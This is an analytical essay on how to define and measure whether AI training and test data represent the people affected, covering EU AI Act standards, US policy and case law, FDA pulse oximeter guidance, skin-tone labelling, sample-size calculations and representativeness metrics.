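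In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards for the AI Act. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* by European Parliament Research. By October 2026 they had published one standard for the Act, on how a provider organises its quality management, and were still developing the rest.

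Two of the unfinished standards matter most here. DIN, the German standards body, lists a November 2026 draft of the first, *Artificial Intelligence - Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This is an odd starting point for a law meant to protect other people, since an applicant may suffer from a bias that neither company thought to exclude. The second, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence - Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, is to define metrics for the representativeness of a dataset. It comes closest to supplying the definition missing from Article 10(3), though a metric alone does not set the score a dataset must reach.

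The drafters have found this hard. James Davenport convenes the working group for both documents. His *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* outlines the bias standard as it stood in June 2025, and its heading "Measures of bias" has the note "help welcomed".

Other existing documents don't fill the gap. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have published the 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. The scope of its third part, given in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024), covers how an organisation manages data quality but expressly excludes detailed methods and metrics. ISO/IEC TR 24027, which Europe adopted as CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), describes ways to measure bias, but it is a technical report and imposes no requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), which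 relates the EU's rules to existing standards, is also a technical report. IEEE, an engineers' association, issued IEEE 7003-2024 on algorithmic bias, which sets out a process in which developers identify the people a system affects, consider whether the data represent them, and record their decisions.

| Document | Position in late 2026 | What it offers | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Published | Data quality measures and management | None |
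| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Published as a technical report | Ways to measure bias | None |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Published | A process for considering bias | None |
| prEN 18283 (bias) | Draft of November 2026 | Measures and requirements | None in its stated scope |
| prEN 18284 (datasets) | In development | Metrics for representativeness | None in its stated scope |

The final European standards are unlikely to set a general pass mark. A draft on managing AI risk, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". This is reasonable, because an error rate that is harmless in a music recommender can be intolerable in a cancer test. But providers will probably still have to decide for themselves how many disabled applicants to include, and defend that number.

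It therefore matters who writes the standards. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of the European standards bodies, questions whether bias can be standardised and whether these bodies can legitimately judge fundamental rights. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a delayed AI standard could skip its final formal vote if the earlier consultation went well. That consultation remains open to all stakeholders, but their comments will be dealt with in the next version. A disability organisation that spots a missing group in the draft could therefore see the standard published before that gap is fixed. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, pressed the Commission on the openness of the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

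### The US order on "woke AI"

The US federal government has taken nearly the opposite approach and treats some diversity requirements as defects. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order argues that Americans will rely on AI for facts, so a model that distorts facts to suit a social agenda is unreliable, and the government should not spend public money on it.

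The order calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive of these agendas. Under the order, DEI in AI includes the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex and the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Its main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

The order has a point about such examples. For a picture of the convention that drafted the US Constitution, the reference population is the 55 delegates, all of whom were white men. A model that varies their race makes the picture more diverse but less representative.

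The order sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful, which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the disclosure requirement by releasing documents such as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), without handing over the model itself. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the breach, the vendor pays for removing the model. The order does not cover private sales, on the ground that government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private market.

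The White House budget office issued its guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on 11 December 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts and obtain basic documents from vendors, including a description of the model and an acceptable use policy, along with a way for users to report bad outputs. They can ask for more, such as details of training and evaluations. The memorandum sets no test that a model must pass, so "neutral" is as open to interpretation as "sufficiently representative".

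Critics attacked both the order's premise and its method. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, said there is no such thing as woke AI, only AI that discriminates and AI that works for everyone. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official under President Biden, argued that the government was using its contracts to push companies into censoring themselves. On this view, an official who decides which ideas count as ideology is not neutral, and companies will apply that official's preferences to every customer because separate models for the government cost too much.

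The wording gives the critics some support, because the order lists "unconscious bias" and "intersectionality" as DEI concepts, and *Gender Shades* is an intersectional study. Although a cautious vendor might hesitate, the better reading is that it can keep publishing error rates for darker-skinned women. The second principle concerns judgements built into a model's outputs, and measuring errors is part of finding out whether a model is accurate. Neither principle forbids collecting more varied data or test results by group. The order conflicts most directly with requirements about outputs, such as a rule that pictures of surgeons should show a mix of people even where most surgeons are men.

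### Disparate impact and local rules

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, even if nobody intended that. In hiring, the four-fifths rule is a rough test for such a disadvantage. The doctrine suits algorithms that make decisions about people, because a model has no intentions to prove and its designers may never have considered the group it harms.

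In April 2025 another of Trump's orders, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, told agencies to stop relying on the disparate impact doctrine as far as the law allows. The order argues that employers who fear liability for any statistical gap will protect themselves by using race to balance their numbers, which is itself discrimination. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga's warning about gaps in selection rates gives this argument some support. But the doctrine already lets employers justify a gap, for instance by showing that a test measures something the job requires, and dropping the doctrine removes their duty to explain the gap. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

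Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue even if federal agencies stop pursuing these cases. Derek Mobley, a job applicant over 40, sued Workday, which makes hiring software, claiming that its screening tools disadvantaged older people, among others. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let the age claim proceed as a collective action.

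States and cities also have their own rules:

- New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools within the year before use. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity and by the two combined, and the employer publishes a summary.
- Illinois made it a civil rights violation from January 2026 for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, or to use postcodes as a proxy for them.
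- California's employment rules of October 2025 apply discrimination law to automated decisions and make an employer's efforts to test for bias relevant to its defence.

New York's law is the most precise about measurement, but it sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool selects one group at 60% of the rate of another complies by publishing that figure, though someone might then use it to sue under a different law. Auditors may also leave a category out of the comparison if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on a handful of people, but the audit may then miss bias against the smallest groups.

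Trump has tried to discourage such laws too. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order singled out Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that a ban on differential impact could force models to give false results. That can happen if a developer equalises outcomes by overriding accurate predictions, but it is much less likely if the developer closes the gap by collecting better data on the group that the model misjudges.

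### Health

Medicine has the most specific guidance on whom data should represent, probably because doctors already expect to know who took part in a trial. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer, Laws and colleagues, 2024) sets out the recommendations of STANDING Together, an international project that consulted more than 350 people in 58 countries. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who document health datasets and 11 are for people who use the data to build or test AI.

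People who document a dataset should report which groups it contains, which are missing and, if they know, why. They should also explain how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, because a receptionist's guess may differ from the patient's own answer. Before testing a tool, developers should identify the groups it might put at risk where it will be used. They should then check how well it performs for each group and report any limits they find. These groups would clearly include people with darker skin for an app that examines moles, and might include residents with dementia for a tool that predicts falls in care homes.

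The recommendations address much of what Article 10 leaves open by having the developer name the population, the groups and the reasons for choosing them, but they set no minimum number of patients or maximum gap in accuracy between groups. They have no legal force of their own, so their effect depends on regulators, journals and hospitals asking for the same information.

Medical device regulators have begun to recommend representative data for AI. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that the data reflect the device's intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, and that manufacturers report performance for subgroups as well as overall. The same month, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which regulators from several countries coordinate their rules, included representative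 datasets among its ten principles for developing medical AI. Neither document is binding.

In the EU, high-risk medical AI will come under Article 10 of the AI Act in August 2028, unless the Commission decides otherwise. The omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. Until it does, makers of medical AI will not know whether the AI Act, medical device law or both will require them to show that their data are representative.

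## Choosing the population, the groups and the sample sizes

Article 10 and the STANDING Together recommendations both leave the developer to decide whom a dataset should represent. The developer must also choose which groups to compare and how many people to test in each. These choices are made before any measurement, and any of them can change the conclusion.

### The reference population

Suppose a city's housing office puts speech recognition on the phone line that tenants call to request repairs. The developer has 1,000 recorded calls for testing, and 100 of the callers (10%) speak English as a second language. Whether that share is large enough depends on the reference population. The shares below are invented.

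| Reference population | Second-language speakers | In the recordings they are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who use the line now | 6% | Over-represented |
| City residents | 14% | Under-represented |
| Tenants, who depend on the repairs | 25% | Under-represented |
| Tenants who would phone if the line understood them | 22% | Under-represented |

Current users are the worst population to choose here, although they are the easiest to count. If the software mishears second-language speakers, many of them will give up and visit the office instead. Their share of calls will then fall, and a dataset with few of them will start to look adequate. The population in the last row avoids this problem, but nobody has a list of those tenants, so the office would have to estimate their number from abandoned calls and visits in person. The census counts city residents, but most of them will never need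 the line. For a panel that advises on the line, all tenants are the better population, since even a tenant who never phones depends on how the office handles repairs.

People also choose a reference population to fit an ideal. Chasalow and Levy discuss *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd's bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life, yet they left Muncie's Black residents out of their results. One table shows how many schoolchildren agreed that the white race was the best on earth, but excludes Black pupils' answers. The Lynds disclosed this in a footnote, but one newspaper still called the book's picture representative of millions of Americans. Early Gallup polls included too few African Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes, partly because these groups did not match the pollsters' idea of a likely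 voter.

### Which attributes, and whose labels

No dataset can match its population on every attribute. Chasalow and Levy cite a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a group tries to assemble a congress to represent all of humanity, and finds that only the whole world could represent it. A developer therefore has to choose which attributes to match, and may choose one because it helps predict where the system will fail or because it matters socially or politically.

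Legal lists mostly reflect the second reason. Britain's Equality Act protects nine characteristics, including religion and marriage, but not accent, which has far more effect on whether an automated phone line recognises what a caller says. The choice of groups also depends on local history. A housing office in Belfast would want to compare Catholics and Protestants, and one in Chennai would want to compare castes. The legal list is a sensible minimum, because a company can be sued over anything on it, but the developer should add any other characteristics that local people and engineers expect to cause problems.

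Someone then has to assign each person to a category. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, suggest choosing between self-description and other people's labels according to what the test is about. Self-description suits questions about how a system treats people with a given identity, since only the person knows their own gender identity, while other people's labels suit questions about appearance. For instance, if a recruiter rejects people for looking foreign, the relevant attribute is how they look to the recruiter, not how they describe themselves.

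### Skin-tone scales

Skin tone is usually recorded on the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised to predict how skin would react to ultraviolet light. He based it on skin, hair and eye colour and a history of sunburn. The first version had four types and was meant for white people. Types V and VI were added later to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. A test set with equal numbers of each type would therefore look balanced, but two thirds of its people would come from the four types designed for white skin.

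The Monk scale, which Google released in 2022, has ten skin tones. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed it to cover a wider range of people without giving raters too many shades to choose from (an older chart has 36).

Schumann and colleagues tested how reliably people apply the Monk scale. They photographed 19 people in varied light and asked five photographers in India and five in the United States to rate the pictures. The Indian panel's median rating was within one tone of Monk's own for 88.9% of images, and the US panel's for 83.4%. The two panels differed significantly on three images. In the examples the paper describes, the Indian photographers chose lighter tones (3 to 5) than the Americans (5 to 7). This is weak evidence of a difference between the panels, since chance alone would produce one or two such results in so many comparisons.

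A larger exercise with trained raters in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana gave firmer evidence that ratings vary by region. Even so, the median of all 25 ratings was within one tone of Monk's rating for 18 of the 19 people. When the lighting may be poor, Schumann and colleagues recommend ten raters per image instead of the usual three, with two from each of five regions.

Individual raters agree much less than these medians suggest. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), one annotator assigned Monk tones to 3,564 people, and two others independently labelled 1,000 of them. Pairs of annotators chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone 88% of the time. The paper calls this agreement excellent because the reliability coefficients were near 0.94. But these coefficients measure disagreement relative to the spread of tones in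 the sample, and this sample was spread evenly, with 100 people at each tone. The same annotators would probably get lower coefficients on an ordinary dataset, where most faces fall within a few tones.

A difference of one tone matters when it moves someone into another group. Suppose a tester sorts people into tones 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10, and the disagreements are spread evenly along the scale. At the agreement rates above, two annotators would put roughly one person in six into different groups. These mistakes place some people in the wrong group, so a test will usually understate the gap between groups.

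The labelling procedure also affects how consistently raters label skin tone. In *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023), 165 people labelled skin tone under different conditions. The order in which the scale appeared and the type of image, such as whether it showed a face, significantly affected how much raters agreed and how confident they were. The choice of scale and the rater's own skin tone had no significant effect. So a better scale can change which people a test set includes without making the labels more consistent. Few researchers report enough to check the consistency of their labels. Of 50 computer vision papers that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, only nine described their labelling in detail, analysed its uncertainty and gave the resulting distribution of skin tones.

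### How many people a test needs

Suppose a developer expects a system to make errors on about 5% of people in a group and wants to know the true rate to within 2 percentage points. If the test includes n people chosen at random and the true rate is p, the measured rate will typically miss p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), its standard error. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Setting 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) equal to the margin m and solving for n gives

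n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m² = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 457 people.

Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the sample size to about 1,825 people. If the developer can't predict the error rate, the safe assumption is 50%, which requires 2,401 people for a 2-point margin.

The 457 must all be people on whom the error could occur. If the error is a failure to detect a disease that one person in ten has, the test needs 457 people with the disease, or about 4,570 people picked at random. Comparing two groups takes even more people. With 457 in each group, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 2.8 points, so the test could easily miss a gap between 5% and 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the developer would need about 2,200 people in each group.

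For a group that makes up 1% of the population, a random sample needs 45,700 people to include 457 members on average. Half of such samples would fall short, and being 95% sure of reaching 457 takes about 49,000 people. Few developers can afford that, so they oversample the group, making it a larger share of the sample than of the population. The sample can still give accurate figures for the whole population, as long as the researcher knows each person's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Chasalow and Levy trace this idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, whose 1934 paper established stratified sampling, in which a researcher samples each group separately.

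If a developer tests 457 people from a group that makes up 1% of the population and 457 from everyone else, and finds error rates of 15% and 5%, the plain average is 10%. Weighting each rate by the group's share of the population gives the true overall error rate of 5.1%.

Oversampling a group reduces the number of tests needed, but not always the work of finding the group's members. Without a list of them, someone may still have to ask 45,700 people a screening question. Recruiting through a community organisation is much cheaper, but it misses members who have no contact with one.

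### Intersectional groups and pooled estimates

Each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, three bands of skin tone and four age bands make 24 groups, which need 10,968 people at 457 each. Adding disability as a yes-or-no attribute doubles that to 21,936. Random sampling becomes impractical even sooner. If half of the 1% group are women and a fifth of those women are over 65, they make up 0.1% of the population, and finding 457 of them at random means sampling about 457,000 people.

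A pooled estimate makes it possible to test fewer people from a small group. A statistical model predicts the error rate for the group from the rates for related groups, then combines the prediction with the group's own results. The fewer people the group has in the test, the more weight the prediction gets. The pooled estimate varies less from sample to sample than the group's own results would, but it assumes that the small group resembles the others.

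*Gender Shades* shows how that can fail. Face++ mislabelled 34.5% of darker-skinned women. A model that added the effects of sex and skin tone seen in the other three groups would have predicted 5.9% (6.0 + 0.7 − 0.8). Suppose the test had included only 20 of these women and found seven errors. That result alone is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 57%. Giving the model's prediction the same weight as 40 more people produces a pooled estimate of 15.6%, less than half the real rate.

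Given enough data, a more flexible model would do better because it could capture combinations whose effect is worse than the sum of their separate effects. Pooling is useful for deciding which small groups to investigate. A high pooled estimate is a good reason to recruit more people from a group, but a low estimate based on 20 people is weak evidence that the system is safe for that group.

### The FDA's draft rule for pulse oximeters

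A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment can distort the reading. MedTech Dive reported that, under 2013 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a study of a new oximeter should include at least 10 people, at least two of them with darkly pigmented skin. With only two such people, a tester can hardly distinguish an effect of skin tone from other differences between individuals.

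A draft replacement, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), is much more exact.

| Part | Recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| Participants | At least 150 healthy adults |
| Skin tone | At least 25% in each of Monk tones 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10 |
| Sex | At least 40% men and 40% women in each skin-tone group |
| Readings | At least 3,000 oximeter readings, each paired with a measurement of blood oxygen |
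| Overall error | Below 3 percentage points (root mean square) |
| Largest difference in average error between skin-tone groups | Below 1.5 points when true oxygen saturation is above 85%, and below 3.5 points from 70% to 85% |

The 25% minimum applies whatever a group's share of the US population, so it ensures coverage rather than proportional representation. A manufacturer must also show that each result is statistically significant, so the real differences have to be well within the limits.

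To stop manufacturers from filling the darkest group with people at its lighter edge, the FDA also says that at least half of the group must score −50° or below on the individual typology angle. A colour-measuring instrument calculates this angle in degrees as arctan((L\* − 50)/b\*), where L\* is the skin's lightness and b\* is its position between blue and yellow. A forehead with an L\* of 30 and a b\* of 15 scores −53° and counts towards the half, but with an L\* of 35 it would score −45° and would not count. The draft also calls for the comparison of errors to be repeated using the angle measured where the sensor touches the skin, so that the result does not depend on raters' labels alone. Matias and colleagues criticise the angle for ignoring redness and for failing on ordinary photographs, though they accept that pixel measurements work well under controlled conditions such as these.

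With 150 participants, the smallest permitted group has 38 people, far fewer than 457. That can be enough because an oximeter gives a number instead of a right or wrong answer, and fewer people are needed to detect an average error. Repeated readings from the same person add less information than readings from new people, because one person's readings tend to err in the same direction. If half of the variation in error came from differences between people, 3,000 readings from 150 people would give only about as much information about the average error as single readings from 286 people.

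The draft's pass criteria compare skin tones but not sexes, and the darkest group could include as few as 16 women, so a problem specific to darker-skinned women might go unnoticed. The participants are healthy, while many of the people who rely on oximeters are ill. The FDA chose healthy participants because the study lowers their oxygen under controlled conditions, which covers a wider range of levels than ordinary patient records would. But the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page lists poor circulation as a factor that affects accuracy, and the draft leaves that mainly to bench tests. The draft also leaves out oximeters sold for sport or general wellness, which the FDA does not review before sale.

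None of these numbers is in force, because the FDA marked its January 2025 draft as non-binding and not for implementation. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeter guidance only as "under construction". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalising the draft was a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year. Until the FDA finalises it, the 2013 guidance, including its figure of two people, still applies.

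### When the attributes are missing

Many developers have plenty of data about people but no record of their ethnicity, disability or skin tone. The most direct remedy is to ask people to describe themselves. Some will refuse, though, and those with the most reason to fear discrimination may refuse most often. If the applicants a hiring tool treats worst leave the question blank, the tool will look fairer than it is.

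A developer can instead infer the attribute, commonly by combining surnames with addresses. Suppose 30% of the people with a certain surname belong to group A, and an applicant with that surname lives in a district that is home to 5% of all group A members but only 1% of everyone else. The odds that the applicant belongs to group A are (0.30 × 0.05) to (0.70 × 0.01), a probability of 68%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname says nothing about where a person lives. The method tends to miss people who took a spouse's name or moved away from districts where their group is concentrated, and a system may treat those people differently from the rest of the group.

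Wrong guesses about people's groups can also hide part of a gap. Suppose a tool rejects 30% of group A and 10% of everyone else, but one person in five in each inferred group is in the wrong one. If the mistakes are unrelated to who gets rejected, the measured rates will be 26% and 14%, and the gap will shrink from 20 points to 12. If they are related, the measured gap could be too large or too small. Guessing does not avoid the privacy problem either. In Europe, an inferred ethnicity is also likely to count as sensitive data, so the conditions of Article 4a would still apply.

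Software can estimate skin tone from photographs. Schumann and colleagues warn that it usually has to detect a face first, and if detection fails more often on darker skin, more dark-skinned people get no label and drop out of the test. Lighting can also distort the estimate, since a person with the darkest Monk tone can look like tone 3 under intense light. Some earlier classifiers had reported accuracy of 99%, but Matias and colleagues attribute such scores to having photographs of the same people in both the training and the test data. Their own model, tested on people who were not in its training data, gets within one tone about 90% of the time. That may be accurate enough to show that a large collection has few dark-skinned faces, as they found in several widely used face datasets, but it is an unreliable basis for assigning any one person to a group.

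A third option is to work with an organisation that already records the attribute, such as a hospital or a statistics office. The developer sends the system's decisions to the organisation, which matches them to its records and returns only the error rates for each group, so the developer never learns anyone's ethnicity. But the records may be old or use categories designed for another purpose, and matching fails more often for people who have moved or whose names officials spell in several ways. These people are likely to include recent migrants, so the organisation should report how many people in each group it failed to match.

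### The objection to categories

Measuring groups means sorting people into them, and critics object that this can reinforce the divisions it records. Chasalow and Levy retell a case from the 1880s, when American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two thirds of the benefit. The insurers justified the lower benefit with census figures showing higher death rates among Black people. The difference was real, and unsurprising so soon after slavery, but the insurers argued that it would always exist.

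The objection still applies if skin tone replaces race. Barrett and colleagues found that many papers treat the two as interchangeable, and skin tone has its own history of discrimination. Even a well-meant scale with ten categories can lead its users to think of people as belonging to ten distinct kinds.

Nobody has to fix a gap between groups that hasn't been measured. Sleep clinics often use pulse oximeters to judge how severe a patient's sleep apnea is. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that investigators at Mass General Brigham compared oxygen readings with breathing events detected from patients' airflow. Scoring by oxygen identified about 20% fewer of these events in Black participants than in white ones, so some Black patients may have been told that their condition was milder than it was. A clinic that didn't record patients' race would have had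 the same problem but couldn't have detected it.

The reply is stronger when group labels are used for testing than when they are used for making decisions. The insurers did harm by using race to set what each customer received. Activists won laws against the practice in several Northern states from 1884, and those laws had to name race to forbid it. A developer can keep group labels out of the system and use them only to check its errors. It can also let people choose several categories or none, and look for a physical cause when error rates differ between groups. The FDA draft asks for race and ethnicity as well as skin tone, and warns that the Monk scale is no substitute for race or ethnicity. Engineers can work on the sensor if errors vary with pigment, but if errors still vary with race after adjusting for pigment, there is another cause, perhaps in how patients get tested.

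The objection is stronger for small groups with a history of persecution, because a list of their members is dangerous in itself. A developer with no plan to act on the result should not compile a list of Roma applicants, no matter how good the statistics would be.

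## Measuring representation in training data

Once a developer has chosen a population and the groups to compare, the next task is to measure how well a dataset represents them. The phrase "representative sample" gives little guidance. In four papers from 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified six ways in which writers used it:

- as praise for the data, without evidence;
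- to claim that nothing in the selection favoured or excluded particular cases;
- for a miniature of the population, with every group in proportion;
- for a typical or ideal case;
- for a sample that covers the population's variety;
- as a vague term for a sampling method that the author goes on to describe.

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) reduces these to three measurable concepts. The first two are reflection (groups in proportion) and coverage (every relevant group present). The third is a set of typical representatives, each standing for a whole group, such as one typical CV per occupation for testing a hiring tool. The usual measure for this third concept is the average distance between a group's members and their representative. If nurses' careers vary widely, testing the tool on one typical nurse's CV reveals little about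 how it treats a nurse who took ten years off.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also surveyed 140 papers that introduced datasets at two 2021 conferences, NeurIPS (machine learning) and ICCV (computer vision). They added two categories of their own, one for synthetic data that imitates real data and one for papers that never mention what their data represent. A paper could fall into several categories.

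| What the paper offers | NeurIPS (108 papers) | ICCV (32 papers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the sampling | 108 | 30 |
| Coverage | 66 | 27 |
| No selective forces | 41 | 7 |
| A miniature | 15 | 10 |
| A synthetic copy | 18 | 5 |
| Typical or ideal cases | 14 | 4 |
| A claim without support | 10 | 2 |
| No mention | 2 | 1 |

Coverage appears in 93 of the 140 papers, and the miniature, meaning data in proportion, appears in only 25. A buyer who reads "representative" as "in proportion" will therefore often misunderstand what a dataset's makers were aiming for. The unsupported claims can also be sweeping. One paper called its set of questions about dates and times "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information" because the questions were sampled from Wikipedia.

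### Datasets that claim to be diverse

Nearly all of those papers described their sampling, but the NeurIPS track required documentation. *Position* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), a wider survey, found larger gaps in 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as diverse. The makers used "diverse" to describe variety in clothing, weather, ethnicity, verbs and forms of conversation, among other things. Only 52.9% explained why the data needed to be diverse, and about three quarters did not discuss the limits of their collection method. Of 21 datasets gathered in the real world, 13 lacked information on who collected the data, where and when.

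Some dataset creators treated size as a substitute for diversity. A larger dataset can contain more kinds of things, but it can also contain more examples of the same kinds, and Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that larger datasets contained more offensive content.

"Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It" proposes that dataset makers borrow the steps social scientists use to measure abstract qualities. They should define the diversity they want, choose something observable that indicates it, and then check that the measurement is reliable (repeating it gives the same result) and valid (it captures what they defined). One team whose dataset the paper surveys wanted geographic diversity because earlier image collections over-represented America and Europe, so it hired photographers in 63 countries. The number of countries is easy to check, but its validity is harder to judge, because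 photographers who all worked in capital cities would give a narrow picture of those countries.

The search covered papers up to September 2022 whose abstracts mentioned diversity or bias, so the percentages describe datasets whose makers raised these topics. The makers of other datasets may have documented even less.

### Measures of reflection

The simplest measure is the representation ratio, *s*/*p*, where *s* is a group's share of the dataset and *p* is its share of the population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal, and a ratio of 0.5 means the group's share of the dataset is half its share of the population.

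To summarise all the groups in one number, a developer can use the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |s − p|

Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences between each group's share of the data and its share of the population, then halves the total because a surplus in one group is counted again as a shortage in another. The result is the fraction of records that would have to be swapped to match the population. The city's equal panel of twenty advisers was three seats away from proportional, so its distance is 3/20, or 0.15.

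Total variation distance treats all categories as equally different, which makes it a poor fit for ordered categories such as age. Suppose people in their eighties make up 10% of a population but none of a dataset. A dataset that replaces them with people in their seventies is less misleading than one that replaces them with people in their twenties, but the distance is 0.10 in both cases.

The earth mover's distance makes the distinction. It treats the two distributions as piles of soil and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other. If m(i, j) is the share moved from category i to category j, and d(i, j) is how far apart the categories are, then

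distance = the smallest possible Σ m(i, j) × d(i, j)

With ten-year age bands, if people in their seventies take the place of the missing 10% who should be in their eighties, the earth mover's distance is 0.10 × 10 = 1 year. If people in their twenties take their place, it is 0.10 × 60 = 6 years. But the developer has to supply the distances between groups, and there is no sensible way to say how far one ethnic group is from another. If every pair of groups is treated as one unit apart, the earth mover's distance equals total variation.

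### Measures of coverage

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend measures of diversity for coverage, and one of these is Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory:

H = −Σ s × ln(s)

Entropy (H) is zero when everyone belongs to one group and highest when all groups are equally large. Most people find its units hard to interpret, so it helps to take the exponential, exp(H), which ecologists call the effective number of species. A dataset with an effective number of 3 is as diverse as one split evenly between three groups.

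The effective number depends on how finely the categories are drawn. Groups with shares of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% have an effective number of 2.5. Splitting the largest group into two equal halves raises this to 3.8 without adding any records. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), a library of 60 data quality measures for medical AI, gives a similar warning for continuous variables, whose entropy depends on how the user sorts values into bins. It also advises caution with small samples. Its guide to entropy applies the formula to measurement errors, where a low value is better because it means the errors are predictable. High entropy can therefore be good or bad depending on what is measured, so a requirement for "high entropy" has to specify the quantity it applies to.

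A more direct measure of coverage is the smallest number of records for any combination of attributes. Suppose a dataset holds 500 lighter-skinned men and 500 darker-skinned women. It is split evenly by sex and by skin tone, so the effective number for each is 2. But it has no darker-skinned men or lighter-skinned women, so the smallest count is zero. Such gaps can be hard to fix even in a huge collection. Researchers who tried to balance ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, could do so for only one attribute at a time because some combinations of attributes had too few pictures.

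### A worked example

In a hypothetical population, groups A, B, C and D make up 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. Three datasets each contain 2,000 records. The first matches these proportions, the second has equal numbers from each group, and the third leaves out group D.

| | Proportional | Equal | Without D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records from A, B, C, D | 1,200, 600, 180, 20 | 500, 500, 500, 500 | 1,212, 606, 182, 0 |
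| Representation ratios | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.42, 0.83, 2.8, 25 | 1.01, 1.01, 1.01, 0 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Effective number of groups | 2.5 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Smallest group | 20 | 500 | 0 |

The proportional dataset is a perfect reflection of the population and the equal one has the best coverage, so which is "more representative" depends on the purpose. A tester can estimate how often a system errs across the whole population by taking a plain average from the proportional dataset. The tester needs the equal dataset to find out whether the system fails group D, because the proportional one includes only 20 people from that group, too few to show anything but a very large problem. The choice is less clear for training. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared the two approaches on US census data and found advantages to each.

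In the last column, leaving out group D changes the distance by only 0.01 and the effective number by about 0.1, because both summary measures give little weight to a group that makes up 1% of the population. A requirement that the distance stay below 0.05 would therefore accept a dataset with nobody from group D. The representation ratio and the smallest count both fall to zero, so a requirement meant to protect small groups should set a minimum for one of them. The count is usually more useful, because group D has a ratio of 1 in the proportional dataset but still has only 20 records.

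### ETSI's census example

A developer might prefer to take the measures from a published standard. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from the European standards body for telecommunications, defines 18 measures with formulas. The report imposes no requirements, but it recommends turning the definitions into a formal specification, which could carry over their flaws.

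ETSI tried some of the measures on a well-known extract from the 1994 US census, with 32,561 people in its training file. Two of the measures concern representation.

| Measure | ETSI's question | ETSI's calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Do the data sufficiently cover the US population? | Race categories present ÷ race categories expected | 5 ÷ 5 = 100% |
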